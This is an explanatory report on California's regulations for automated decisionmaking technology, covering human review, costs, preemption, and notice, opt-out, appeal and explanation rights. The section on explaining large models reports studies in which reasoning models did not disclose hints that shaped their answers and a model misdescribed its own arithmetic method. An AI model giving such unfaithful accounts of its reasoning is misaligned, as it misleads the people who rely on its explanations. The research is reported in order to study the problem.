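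When the agency changed the verb to "substantially replaces", critics argued that companies could now escape the rules by adding a token human reviewer. Some commenters drew a comparison with New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of certain hiring software, and argued that employers had avoided that law by keeping a person in the process. They also cited research showing automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated recommendations. For example, a recruiter who sees a score of 20 out of 100 may reject the applicant without seriously considering whether the score is right.

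One proposed remedy was to require reviewers to have enough time and resources, and the authority to change a decision. The California Privacy Protection Agency replied that the rules already require a reviewer to analyse the technology's output, which includes spending the necessary time on it. It also rejected the idea that a business could simply declare itself outside the rules, because doing so while still using the technology to replace human judgment would break the law.

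The reply gives regulators a basis for acting against sham reviews, but they would first need to learn how a company's reviewers work, such as how long they spend on each case. On bias, the agency noted that other laws already prohibit unlawful discrimination. Those laws may not help an applicant whom the software has misjudged if its mistakes do not affect any protected group more than others.

The critics also had a good argument from the statute, because voters had told the agency to provide opt-out rights covering profiling. Under the final rules, an employer can predict every worker's performance without offering an opt-out, provided that a manager properly reviews the results before making decisions. The agency could answer that the statute let it decide how far the rights should extend. That may make the narrower rules lawful, but it does not show that they give voters what they expected.

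Many businesses still found the May text too broad. Some worried that it would cover hiring platforms, inventory systems and routine bonus calculations. Others feared that the phrase "includes profiling" could bring in ordinary personalisation, such as choosing which articles to show a reader. The agency rejected most of these objections but specified that profiling counts only if it replaces or substantially replaces human decisionmaking. Another commenter worried that companies would claim their AI systems were exempt because the text no longer mentioned AI. The agency replied that the definition covers any technology that fits it.

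### What the rules would cost

The agency originally estimated that the whole package would cost businesses $9.725 billion over ten years, then reduced the estimate to $4.835 billion for the adopted text. Both figures cover much more than the rules on automated decisions.

| Part of the package | Estimated cost over ten years, final text | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cybersecurity audits | $3.438 billion | 71% |
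| Risk assessments | $621 million | 13% |
| Automated decisionmaking technology | $448 million | 9% |
| Updates to existing rules | $328 million | 7% |

The cost estimates depend mainly on how many companies must comply and how many hours the work takes. The CPPA expected the rules on automated decisions, which give people a right to refuse such decisions, to apply to 5,233 firms, or 10% of the businesses it counted. The estimated cost works out to about $86,000 per firm over ten years.

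The agency based the 10% figure on its "knowledge and expertise" about how businesses use such technology. It used the same expertise to estimate that the changes would cut the hours needed for a risk assessment by 10% and for a cybersecurity audit by 25%. These estimates are informed guesses, and the number of firms is especially uncertain because a company can leave the group by having a person make its decisions.

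Part of the fall in estimated costs came from a changed assumption, not from narrower rules. The agency at first assumed that a business already using a recognised cybersecurity framework would need 30% fewer hours for an audit. It later applied this reduction to every business, reasoning that existing law already requires them all to have reasonable security. Combined with a 25% cut that did reflect a lighter duty, this reduced the estimated hours by almost half for a business that had not received the reduction before (0.75 × 0.7 = 0.525).

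CalChamber considered the original estimate far too low. It argued that restrictions on advertising would also reduce online publishers' income and raise businesses' cost of finding new customers. Small businesses trying to grow through targeted ads could suffer most. These costs are real, but they became much less relevant once the agency dropped the advertising opt-out.

The agency's estimate of the benefits over ten years rose from $186 billion to $282 billion, even though it had weakened and delayed the cybersecurity audits. The agency said that reductions in cybercrime would accumulate once the audits were fully in place. That explains why benefits grow over time, but not why weaker and later audits would prevent more cybercrime in total.

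The estimated benefits consist only of avoided losses from cybercrime. The agency did not put a value on other benefits, such as a worker's ability to challenge a wrong decision about her pay. The figures therefore give some idea of what the profiling rules cost, but they are almost no help in judging whether broader rules would have been worth it.

### Court challenges

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have sued over the rules on automated decisions. The Chamber took the agency to court over an earlier set of CCPA rules and in 2023 persuaded a trial judge to delay their enforcement, but an appeals court reversed that decision in February 2024.

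The cuts removed much of the reason to sue. The Chamber had asked the agency to limit the opt-out to significant decisions made without human involvement, and the final rules broadly do that. But a challenge could still come once the duties begin to affect businesses in 2027.

A legal challenge would likely target the notice that businesses must give before using the technology. The Chamber argued that the statute authorises rules on answering people's requests, not rules that make businesses volunteer information. The agency kept the notice, reasoning that people need it to decide whether to opt out. A court would probably find this persuasive, since few people can opt out of a process they do not know about.

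The federal government could also sue. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, though the department does not appear to have challenged these rules.

### Federal attempts to override state rules

Congress could override California's rules even if no court finds fault with them. The most direct threat is the SECURE Data Act, a national privacy bill that Republican Representative John Joyce introduced on 22 April 2026 (Zweifel-Keegan and Botero, *SECURE Data Act*, 2026). Supporters want one national standard to replace nearly two dozen state laws (Bloomberg Government, *California Privacy Agency Opposes 'Weaker' Federal Privacy Bill*, 2026).

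In its letter *H.R. 8413, The SECURE Data Act* (2026), the California Privacy Protection Agency told the House Energy and Commerce Committee that it opposed the bill. The agency warned that the bill would override any state law related to its provisions. The bill does not require risk assessments, and the agency argued that it would also stop states from requiring them. Companies would have 45 days to fix any violation, and only the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general could enforce the law. The agency asked Congress to set a minimum standard that states could exceed.

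The bill has made little progress. Committee members divided along party lines at a hearing on 3 June 2026, according to StateScoop's *House subcommittee splits on SECURE Data Act that preempts state privacy laws* (2026).

Bills about AI pose a less certain threat. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports that the override would apply to laws on AI development. California's rules mostly concern how businesses use automated technology, so they might largely survive. The override would be more likely to reach the duty to assess the risks of training that technology.

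A Senate draft would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Its effect on California would depend on what counts as an AI law. The agency removed the term "artificial intelligence" from its rules, which might slightly help them avoid being overridden, but a broad federal definition could still cover them.

News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that by late September Congress seemed unlikely to pass major AI legislation before the November elections. Democrats then won control of both chambers from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects state laws to keep differing but thinks a federal standard is possible. Unless both chambers pass the SECURE Data Act first, it will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January, two days after businesses must start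 complying with California's rules on automated decisions. Its Republican sponsors would then have to reintroduce it in a House controlled by Democrats.

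## Which automated decisions are covered

The rules on automated decisions apply when a business uses automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT) to make a "significant decision" about a consumer. The agency's regulations define both terms. The rules may cover software that rejects a mortgage applicant without any human involvement. They don't cover film recommendations, which aren't significant decisions, or a loan officer's own decision to reject an applicant after reading her file, which isn't made with ADMT.

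### What counts as ADMT

Under the California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations, automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT) is any technology that processes personal information and "uses computation to replace human decisionmaking" or to "substantially replace" it. As with profiling, simple software can qualify, such as a short program that rejects every job applicant without a degree. Software that uses last year's sales totals to work out how many staff a shop needs on Saturday does not qualify because it doesn't process personal information, but software that then picks which employees will work may, since it uses information about them.

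Under the regulations, a technology "substantially replaces" human decisionmaking when a business uses its output to make a decision "without human involvement". This is narrower than the ordinary meaning, which might include a tool that does nine-tenths of the work. A tool can therefore influence almost every outcome and still not be ADMT, as long as someone is properly involved each time. The regulations do not define "replace" separately, and it is hard to think of a tool that would replace human decisionmaking without also substantially replacing it.

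Human involvement requires a reviewer who meets three conditions:

- She knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision.
- She analyses the output and any other information relevant to making or changing the decision.
- She has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

A business has used ADMT in each of the following cases if nobody else reviews the decision. A clerk sees a risk score of 0.7 but lacks the necessary knowledge to tell whether a high number is good or bad. A manager understands the score but approves it without opening the application, and so has not analysed anything. A call-centre worker understands the score, reads the file and disagrees, but has no power to overrule the software.

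Some commenters asked the California Privacy Protection Agency to replace "relevant" with "necessary", and to require only that reviewers be able to analyse outputs when appropriate, not that they check every result. The agency refused, but said a reviewer does not have to analyse "all" information. This leaves some uncertainty, because "any other information" that is relevant sounds close to all of it. A sensible reading is that the reviewer must look at enough to have a real chance of noticing when the software is wrong.

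### What counts as a significant decision

A significant decision is one that results in the provision or denial of services or opportunities in five fields.

| Field | What it includes | Limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Financial or lending services | Loans and other credit, bank accounts, money transfers, cheque cashing, instalment plans | Does not mention insurance |
| Housing | Any home or sleeping place, even for a temporary stay | Excludes decisions based only on vacancy or successful payment |
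| Education | Admission, diplomas and other credentials, suspension, expulsion | Excludes anything not listed |
| Employment and independent contracting | Hiring, pay, bonuses and other benefits, allocation of work, promotion, demotion, suspension, dismissal | Covers allocation of work only for employees |
| Healthcare | Diagnosis, prevention and treatment of illness, and assessment or care of someone's health | None stated |

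The CPPA changed "includes" to "means" in the lists for education and employment, so both lists are complete. Automatically grading one essay is therefore not a significant decision by itself, but deciding to withhold a diploma is.

The limit on allocating work matters to gig workers. A delivery app makes a significant decision when its software sets an independent courier's pay for each delivery, but not when the software chooses which courier gets an order. The app could cut a courier's income by sending her fewer orders without changing her rate. If it stopped sending her orders altogether, she could argue that it had dismissed her.

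The definition of housing appears to include hotel rooms and vacation rentals. A booking site probably makes a significant decision when it refuses a guest because its software predicts that the guest will hold a party, but it does not make one when it confirms a room because the room is available and the guest has paid.

The regulations expressly exclude advertising, even for something in one of the five fields. If an advertiser's software never showed a woman an advert for an engineering job, the ADMT rules would not apply, though discrimination law might. She cannot apply for a job she has not heard about, so the effect may be the same as rejecting her.

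Decisions about insurance, criminal justice, and essential goods and services are also not covered, because the agency removed them from its 2024 proposal. An insurer can let software refuse someone a policy without following the ADMT rules, though it may have to follow them when it hires staff. According to Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits* (2025), insurers that qualify as businesses must comply with the CCPA for any personal information that the state's Insurance Code does not govern. A supermarket that uses facial recognition to turn away suspected shoplifters is also outside the ADMT rules, although it would need a risk assessment for processing biometric data.

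### Hard cases

The definitions clearly cover or exclude some automated decisions, but whether they cover others depends on facts that only an investigation could establish, or on how the agency and the courts interpret the text.

| Case | Do the ADMT rules apply? | Does the text settle it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software ranks résumés and nobody reads the bottom half | Yes, for the unread half | Mostly |
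| A lender rejects everyone below a fixed score | Yes, unless federal law exempts the data | Yes, but the exemption is wide |
| A manager approves 200 recommendations an hour | Probably | No, it depends on how she reviews them |
| A spreadsheet formula sets bonuses | Yes, if it evaluates staff and nobody reviews the result | Yes, except for agreed commissions |
| A shop tailors a price to the shopper | No | Yes, for ordinary goods |
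| A landlord buys a tenant score and glances at it | Probably, unless an exemption applies | No |

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, software ranks them, and a recruiter reads only the top 500 applications. Hiring is a significant decision, and the other 500 applicants have lost their chance without anyone reviewing or analysing the software's output for them. This weakens any argument by the company that the software only sorts applications and that the recruiter chose where to stop. The California Privacy Protection Agency took a similar view of software that narrows a pool of candidates by search terms. When commenters asked for an exemption, it replied that the rules would apply if a business used the software to make a significant decision without human involvement.

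The answer is less certain if the recruiter reads the applications in ranked order and hires the 30th applicant. She never decided to reject the 400th, and would have read his application if nobody ranked above him had been suitable. The company could argue that he was not hired because the job had already been filled. But his application went unread because of his low rank, so the rules probably apply, although the text does not address this directly.

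A lender that automatically refuses every applicant with a score below 620 uses automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT). This is true even if an executive chose the cut-off carefully, because she chose it before the applicant applied and has not reviewed the applicant's score.

Many loans still fall outside the rules because the CCPA exempts data under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, as Wyrick Robbins' *New CCPA Risk Assessment and Automated Decision Making Technology Regulations* points out. That act covers financial products for personal, family or household use, which include most mortgages, credit cards and car loans. Lending may therefore be one of the fields where the rules matter least, even though it comes first in the definition of a significant decision. A sole trader seeking a loan for her business might still be able to use the California rules, unless the separate exemption for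 credit reports applied.

A manager who approves 200 recommendations an hour has 18 seconds for each. If the recommendations are to reject job applicants, the manager has to consider both the score and the application in that time. The regulations set no minimum review time or maximum number of cases. Eighteen seconds might be enough to confirm that an applicant for a driving job has no licence, but not to judge whether a low score for "leadership potential" is fair.

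An investigator could check how often the manager opened the applications and how often she disagreed with the software. A low rate of disagreement is weak evidence by itself, because even a careful reviewer would rarely disagree with good software. A more informative test would be to add some plainly wrong recommendations and see how many she catches.

The definition of automated decisionmaking technology excludes certain ordinary tools, including spreadsheets, calculators, databases and spellcheckers, but only if they do not replace human decisionmaking. If an employer used a spreadsheet to score staff on attendance, sales and customer ratings, then paid bonuses by score without anyone reviewing the results, the exclusion would not apply, because the spreadsheet would have replaced a manager's judgment about bonuses.

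The National Law Review notes that an earlier draft gave the example of a business using a spreadsheet to decide promotions. The CPPA deleted the draft's examples as unnecessary. It also explained that businesses cannot avoid the rules by setting up the listed tools to make significant decisions without human involvement.

The regulations list incentive pay without an exception for fixed formulas, and the agency rejected a comment arguing that decisions based solely on a calculator should be out of scope. A spreadsheet that calculates a salesperson's commission at the 2% rate in her contract may therefore be covered. It is reasonable to argue that the spreadsheet replaces no human decision, because the employer made the decision when it agreed to the rate.

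The ADMT rules do not apply when a shop charges a customer more for ordinary goods because its software predicts that she will pay the higher price. Ordinary goods are not in any of the five fields.

It is less clear whether the rules cover loan interest and rents. A bank might approve two similar borrowers but let its software charge one of them twice the interest. That decision results in the provision of a loan, so it arguably fits the definition even though the borrower got the loan. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, suggests a narrower reading by contrasting California's focus on provision or denial with a Colorado law that expressly covers some price differences. The rules cover pay more clearly because the regulations list compensation. They can therefore apply to what a delivery app pays a courier but not to what it charges the customer for the same delivery.

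A landlord buys a tenant score for an applicant, sees that it is 62, and refuses her. He has the authority to decide, but he may not know what a score of 62 predicts, and he has only looked at the score, not analyzed it. If he also checked her income and read her references, he would have a stronger claim that he made the decision himself.

She may have no rights under the ADMT rules even if he did not. Many landlords are too small to count as businesses under the CCPA, and Zweifel-Keegan expects the revenue threshold to rise to about $28 million in 2027. Tenant-screening reports are also generally consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, so the landlord's use of the score may be exempt.

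The same definitions apply to AI agents, which can carry out a whole task with little supervision. The California Privacy Protection Agency said the rules would apply to an agent only if a business used it as ADMT to make a significant decision. It was responding to a commenter who worried that the rules would cover agents that automate routine business functions. The rules therefore do not cover an agent that reorders stock, but they do cover one that assigns shifts to warehouse employees without human involvement, because allocating work to employees counts as a significant decision.

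### Nominal reviewers

During the rulemaking, critics warned that companies would use token reviewers to escape the rules. The agency is right that its text does not allow this. It calls the definition a "performance-based standard", and a reviewer who approves every recommendation without reading it does not meet its conditions, whatever their job title.

The conditions will be harder to enforce. Under these rules, a business that believes its reviewers are properly involved does not have to tell applicants that it uses the software. It also does not have to do a risk assessment, unless it needs one for another reason. The people affected may therefore not know of anything to complain about, and the agency may never hear of the case.

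Proper review is also expensive. At five minutes each, 10,000 job applications would take more than 800 hours. This gives companies a reason to review applications less carefully, but an honest company must either pay for real review or give applicants the new rights. Either would be better than software that rejects people with no review and no rights.

A reviewer can meet all the conditions and still defer to the software, which is why the privacy group EPIC (2025) objected to leaving out technology that only assists a human decision. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong.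 The most experienced group's accuracy fell from about 82% to about 45%. These radiologists knew how to interpret a suggested rating, had the images in front of them and were free to disagree, so they would probably have met California's conditions.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations, sometimes with recommendations from a simulated AI system. Without AI, or with recommendations that showed no racial preference, people chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one racial group, people favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. Recruiters filling real jobs might behave differently.

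Neither study measured how often Californian employers or lenders follow their software's advice. But the results support EPIC's objection because they suggest that a real review often changes less than the agency seems to have assumed in its rules. One commenter wanted reviewers to consider a developer's thorough description of the technology's logic, but the agency declined to require this. Such a description might have helped the landlord understand his tenant score, though the radiologists' results suggest that expertise reduces deference to software without removing it.

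### Two broader tests

Colorado's new law, SB 26-189, does not let a company avoid its duties just by adding a reviewer. Governor Jared Polis approved it on 14 May 2026, and it replaced key parts of the state's earlier AI law before that law took effect, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026). The new law's main duties begin on 1 January 2027, the same day as California's.

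Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) imposes duties when technology is used to "materially influence" an important decision. The technology's output must be more than a minimal factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. The law can apply when a score contributed to a rejection, even if a manager read the whole file.

Colorado mainly treats human review as a remedy. Someone who receives an adverse decision can ask for it, to the extent that it is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have training, consider relevant primary evidence, such as the application itself, and not "default to the system output". This last requirement addresses the problem in the radiology study more directly than California's conditions do, but it will be hard to prove that a reviewer defaulted to a recommendation rather than agreed with it.

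The Colorado law also covers insurance, essential government services, and price differences that seriously limit someone's access to something in its listed fields. It has no minimum company size and applies to nonprofits, as Zweifel-Keegan notes. But it is narrower than California's rules in some ways. It covers work only where an employer-employee relationship exists or may exist, so an independent courier could not use it to question her pay. It also generally excludes routine scheduling and lacks California's right to opt out. Neither law covers a shop's tailored prices for ordinary goods.

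California adopted a broader test for discipline and dismissal when Governor Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026. According to WilmerHale, the California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored the bill, and CalChamber led the opposition, arguing that its definitions were too broad.

SB 947 prohibits employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers, as CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) explains. An employer that relies primarily on such a system must also arrange human review, notify the worker and provide access to data. These duties begin on 1 July 2027. *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (2026), a news report republished by the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, adds that the reviewer must corroborate the decision, which suggests that agreeing with the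 software is not enough.

Suppose the parcel company's software recommends dismissing the driver for harsh braking and late deliveries. Her manager understands the recommendation, reads her delivery records and could overrule the software, but follows it. The CCPA's rules on automated decisions do not apply, because the manager's review counts as human involvement. From July 2027, SB 947 would still give the driver notice and access to data if the company relied primarily on the software. If she worked in Denver, Colorado's law would apply because the recommendation affected the outcome.

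If no manager had been involved, the CCPA's ADMT rules would apply, but from July 2027 the company would also be breaking SB 947 unless it added a reviewer. A reviewer who could corroborate the dismissal would probably also meet the CCPA's conditions for human involvement, and the ADMT rules would then no longer apply. For dismissals, those rules may therefore matter most in the first six months of 2027.

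## Notice, refusal, appeal and explanation

From 1 January 2027, a business that lets software make a significant decision must tell people beforehand, usually offer them a way to refuse or appeal, and explain the decision if they ask. Suppose Dana applies online for a flat on 1 March 2027. The landlord is a property company with $40 million in annual revenue, so it is large enough to be a business under the CCPA. Its software scores each application from 0 to 100 and rejects those below 55, and nobody reviews the rejections.

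### Whether federal law takes over

If Dana wanted an ordinary personal loan, the exemption for banking data would probably remove her rights under these rules. A company that only rents out homes is not normally a financial institution under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, so the exemption should not apply to her flat rental.

The exemption for credit reports is harder to avoid. EPIC's *Unbridled and Underregulated* (2025) explains that consumer reporting agencies sell reports and scores to landlords as well as lenders. The exemption covers both the agencies that sell such reports and the businesses that use them. According to the wording reproduced in Zwicky's *California Delete Act Exemptions* (2026), it applies where the Fair Credit Reporting Act regulates the activity and authorises that use of the information. If the company refused Dana because of a tenant-screening report, she would probably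 have to rely on federal law.

Suppose the company buys no reports. Its software uses her application form, a payslip, a letter from her employer and the company's records of a flat she rented from it three years ago. Neither exemption should apply to this information.

Many landlords combine both kinds of data. Because the exemptions mostly cover data and not whole companies, Dana might have rights over the software's use of her payslip but not over its use of a bought credit score. The regulations do not explain how a company should handle this. An explanation that left out the credit score could omit the main reason for the refusal.

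### The notice before use

The company must show Dana a "Pre-use Notice" at or before the time it collects the information its software will process. For an online application, this means before she submits the form. The company collected her old tenancy records for another purpose, so it must also notify her before it runs those through the software. A single notice can cover both the application and the old records.

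The California Privacy Protection Agency regulations specify what the notice must contain.

| What the notice must cover | What Dana might read |
| --- | --- |
| The specific purpose | Software decides whether to accept or refuse rental applications |
| How the software uses personal information, and which categories affect the output | It compares income, time in current job and past rent payments with those of earlier tenants |
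| The type of output and how the company uses it | A score from 0 to 100, which alone decides the application |
| How to opt out or appeal, or which other exception applies | A link to an opt-out form, or instructions for an appeal |
| What happens to people who opt out | A lettings manager decides (the company can leave this out if it relies on an exception) |
| How to ask for an explanation | A link to a request form |
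| The ban on retaliation | The company may not penalise her for using her CCPA rights |

The notice must be prominent and in plain language. The company can't give the purpose as just "to make a significant decision", because that wouldn't tell Dana which decision the software will make. But it can put the details of how the software works behind a link, and it can include the whole notice in the general privacy notice it already gives when it collects data. Combining the notices saves the company from producing a separate document, but makes Dana more likely to scroll past the important part.

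The company does not have to publish the weight of each factor, the software's error rate or the share of applicants it refuses. The CPPA required less detail than it had first proposed, to make the notice simpler for businesses to write.

When the company explains how the software works, it can also leave out trade secrets and information that would weaken its defences against security incidents, fraud or physical danger. It could probably keep its formula secret, and it might also withhold the cut-off of 55 if publishing it would help applicants exaggerate their income by just enough. It could not use these grounds to hide the software's purpose or Dana's rights.

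One notice can cover repeated decisions. An employer that regularly uses software to allocate work can notify an employee once, so she may have forgotten the notice by the time a decision hurts her.

### The right to refuse

If the company offers an opt-out, it must give Dana at least two ways to use it, including an online form linked from the notice. A cookie banner is not enough by itself, because cookies concern the collection of data and not necessarily its use in decisions. The company may not require her to create an account or pass formal identity checks, but it can ask for the information it needs to find her application. It can reject a request if it has documented, good-faith reasons to think the request is fraudulent.

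If Dana opts out before the software runs, the company must not run it on her information. If she opts out later, the company must stop as soon as feasibly possible and within 15 business days, and tell its contractors to stop too. Opting out later does little to help if the software refuses applicants within seconds, so in practice Dana has to decide while she is filling in the form, before she knows whether it would have accepted her.

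It is unclear whether a late opt-out can undo a refusal. The CPPA deleted a sentence banning businesses from using or keeping information the software had already processed, because it thought a business that stops processing "already cannot use nor retain that information". On that view, the company could no longer rely on Dana's score after she opted out. But the regulations do not expressly require it to decide again.

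They also set no standards for the alternative process. Suppose the company has a lettings manager review the applications of people who opt out, along with the software's scores. The company could argue that software is not ADMT when a person properly reviews its output. But after an opt-out, the company may not process Dana's information "using that ADMT", and it uses this same tool to decide everyone else's applications. The manager should therefore probably decide without the score.

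The company may not punish Dana for opting out, for example by charging her a higher deposit, but a slow manual review is harder to challenge. If the software answers in a minute and the manager takes two weeks, applicants who opt out may lose flats to those who don't, even if the company never meant to penalise them.

### When a business need not offer an opt-out

The California Privacy Protection Agency regulations contain three exceptions.

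The broadest exception applies to every kind of significant decision and lets a business offer an appeal to a human reviewer instead of an opt-out. The reviewer must consider whatever the person submits and meet roughly the same conditions as a human whose involvement in the original decision would have kept the software outside the rules. The business must explain clearly how to appeal, and the process must be easy and take few steps.

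Offering an appeal takes a business much less time than reviewing every decision, because it only has to review the decisions people appeal. If 10,000 people apply for flats and 200 appeal, reviews of five minutes each take about 17 hours, compared with more than 800 hours for all 10,000. Many companies will probably choose the appeal for this reason, and it also lets them keep using the software on everyone.

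The exception for hiring and admissions applies when a business deciding whether to hire or admit someone uses the technology "solely" to assess their ability to perform at work or in an educational programme. The technology must also work for the business's purpose and must not unlawfully discriminate. A test that scores a programmer's code could qualify, but a tool that predicts how soon she will leave probably could not, because it doesn't measure ability.

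A similar exception applies when an employer uses technology solely to allocate work or set pay, again provided the technology works properly and does not discriminate. An employer that used a productivity tool both to assign shifts and to choose whom to demote would not qualify, so it would have to offer an opt-out or an appeal.

The agency made the two employment exceptions easier to use before it adopted the rules. The 2024 proposal required the technology to be necessary for the purpose, and required the business to have evaluated it and to have policies and training to ensure that it worked and did not discriminate. The adopted rules require only that the technology works for the purpose and does not discriminate. A business that never tested its hiring software can still claim the exception, though it may lose it if an investigator shows that the software does not work.

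The regulations do not define "works". Suppose 50% of all applicants would do a job well, and 55% of those the software picks would. The employer could say that the tool works because it beats choosing at random. An applicant could reply that it is still wrong about almost half of the people it picks. The notice must name the exception the employer relies on, but it need not include evidence that the tool meets the conditions.

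| Decision | What can replace the opt-out |
| --- | --- |
| Loans, housing and healthcare | A human appeal |
| Hiring and admission | A human appeal, or the exception for assessing ability |
| Pay and allocation of work | A human appeal, or the exception for those uses |
| Promotion, demotion, suspension and dismissal | A human appeal |
| Diplomas, and suspension or expulsion from a course | A human appeal |

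A job applicant may therefore have no right to appeal and no way to refuse the software except by not applying. If she gets the job, the employer can use software to assign her shifts and set her pay under similar conditions. She might not be able to refuse or appeal until the employer uses software to consider her for promotion or dismissal. Even where she can't refuse or appeal, she would still be entitled to the notice and an explanation.

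Dana is better protected because neither employment exception applies to housing. Her landlord must let her either opt out or appeal, and chooses to offer an appeal.

### A refusal that need not mention software

On 3 March, the software gives Dana a score of 46 and the company emails her to say her application was unsuccessful. The email does not have to mention the software, her right to an explanation or the appeal, so she has to remember the notice from two days earlier or find it again.

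The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) would have given the company 15 business days, until 24 March, to tell her that it had used automated technology to refuse her. The company would also have had to tell her how to ask for an explanation and how to appeal. The final rules dropped this requirement, as the National Law Review notes.

The deleted notice would have covered people whom a business refused housing, loans or healthcare, and workers and students who suffered certain setbacks, such as dismissal, a pay cut or expulsion. It would not have covered rejected job applicants.

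In cases like Dana's, the deletion saved businesses very little. The 2024 text let a company put the information in a message it was already sending, so her landlord could have added a short paragraph to its email. People still receive the notice before use, but few applicants study appeal instructions before they have anything to appeal. Someone who applies for ten flats in a week may also not remember which landlords use software.

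Federal law shows that such notices are practical. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a landlord that refuses an applicant because of a consumer report must tell the applicant and name the agency that supplied the report. If the company had bought a report on Dana, she would have learned more when it refused her, though she would probably have lost her rights under California's rules.

### Asking for an explanation

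Dana finds the notice and asks for an explanation on 8 March. The company must first verify her identity, which it did not have to do for an opt-out, because the answer will contain personal information. It must then explain in plain language:

- the specific purpose for which it used the software
- the logic of the software, in enough detail for her to understand how it processed her information to produce an output about her
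- the outcome, including how the company used the output and whether anything else affected the decision
- any plans to use the same output for another significant decision about her
- how to use her other CCPA rights

Under the 2024 proposal, the company would have had to give Dana more detail about the logic, including the output, the key parameters that affected it, and how the logic's assumptions and limitations applied to her. Under the final text, the explanation of the logic "may include" the parameters and the output. Dana should still be able to get her score through the right to know, because the score is an inference about her.

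The exceptions for trade secrets, security, fraud and safety apply again. If the company withholds something on these grounds, it must explain why and disclose the rest.

A business that has used the technology on someone more than four times in 12 months may give her a less specific answer, summarizing the outputs and the factors that affected them on average. An employee whose shifts are set by software each week could learn what usually affected her schedule, but not why she lost a particular shift.

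### What counts as "logic" in a large model

The explanation is easy if the software adds up points, for example 20 for Dana's income, 10 for time in her job and 16 for past rent payments, because the company can show her the sum. The explanation is much harder if the software is a machine-learning model that combines thousands of small rules, because no short formula describes what it does.

Companies often use attribution methods for such models, which divide the difference between a person's score and an average score among the model's inputs. One common method uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. Suppose the model uses only income and time in a job, and the average applicant scores 60. Using only Dana's income, the model would give an average score of 54, and using only her time in the job, it would give an average of 58. Using both, it gives her 46.

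Adding her income first lowers the score by 6 points, from 60 to 54. Adding it second lowers the score by 12, from 58 to 46. The Shapley value for income is the average of these changes, −9. For time in the job, the changes are −2 and −8, so its Shapley value is −5. The two values add up to the whole difference of −14 points.

The company could then tell Dana that her income mattered most. But the numbers would change if the company compared her with accepted applicants instead of all applicants, even though the decision was the same. The method also splits the effect of the combination equally between the two facts, which is only a convention.

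Another approach is to find a change that would have reversed the decision, such as an extra $700 of monthly income. This is easier to understand and gives her something to aim for. But several changes might have worked, including four more years in her job, and the company can choose which one to report. Neither approach shows whether the model's pattern is accurate or fair.

A company could also design a model to mislead these methods. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues built models that made decisions using race alone, but two popular attribution methods often pointed to an irrelevant factor.

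Large language models pose a different problem because they can write explanations of their own decisions. If the landlord's software were a chatbot that read the whole application, the company could ask it why it had refused Dana and send her the answer, which might be fluent but wrong. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues put hints about the answers into test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 only 39%.

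Researchers can also examine a model's internal computation. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey, Wes Gurnee and colleagues, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model instead described the method taught at school, which involves carrying the one. The researchers found their tracing method satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so a landlord could not yet rely on it to answer every request. Newer models have overtaken those used in both studies, but a more capable model does not necessarily give more faithful reasons.

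The CPPA calls the explanation requirement a "flexible, performance-based standard" and says that people need enough information to decide whether to use other rights, such as the right to correct. The regulations do not require a complete account of how a model works.

Suppose Dana's payslip covered two weeks, but the software read her $2,450 pay as a monthly figure. An explanation that cites only "income" would not reveal the mistake, but adding the $2,450 figure would. To meet the standard, a company should probably tell people which facts mattered and what values the software used for them. A paragraph that a chatbot wrote afterwards would not be enough unless the company had good reason to think it was accurate.

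The regulations make no exception for a model that is too complicated to explain. A business that cannot tell people how its software used their information should therefore not use that software for significant decisions without proper human review.

### The appeal

Dana can appeal as soon as the company refuses her, but she may want to see the explanation first. The company has 10 business days to confirm that it has received each request. As with other CCPA requests, it must answer within 45 days, or 90 if it explains the delay. In the table, she asks for an explanation on 8 March, appeals on the day she receives it, and gets each answer on the last permitted day.

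| Step | Without extensions | With both extensions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dana asks for an explanation | 8 March | 8 March |
| The company confirms the request | 22 March | 22 March |
| The company explains, and Dana appeals | 22 April | 6 June |
| The company answers the appeal | 6 June | 4 September |

She could save weeks by sending both requests at once, but she would have to argue against a decision she does not yet understand. The regulations do not require the company to keep the flat empty while she waits. An appeal is more useful to a student whose college has withheld a diploma, because the college can still award it months later.

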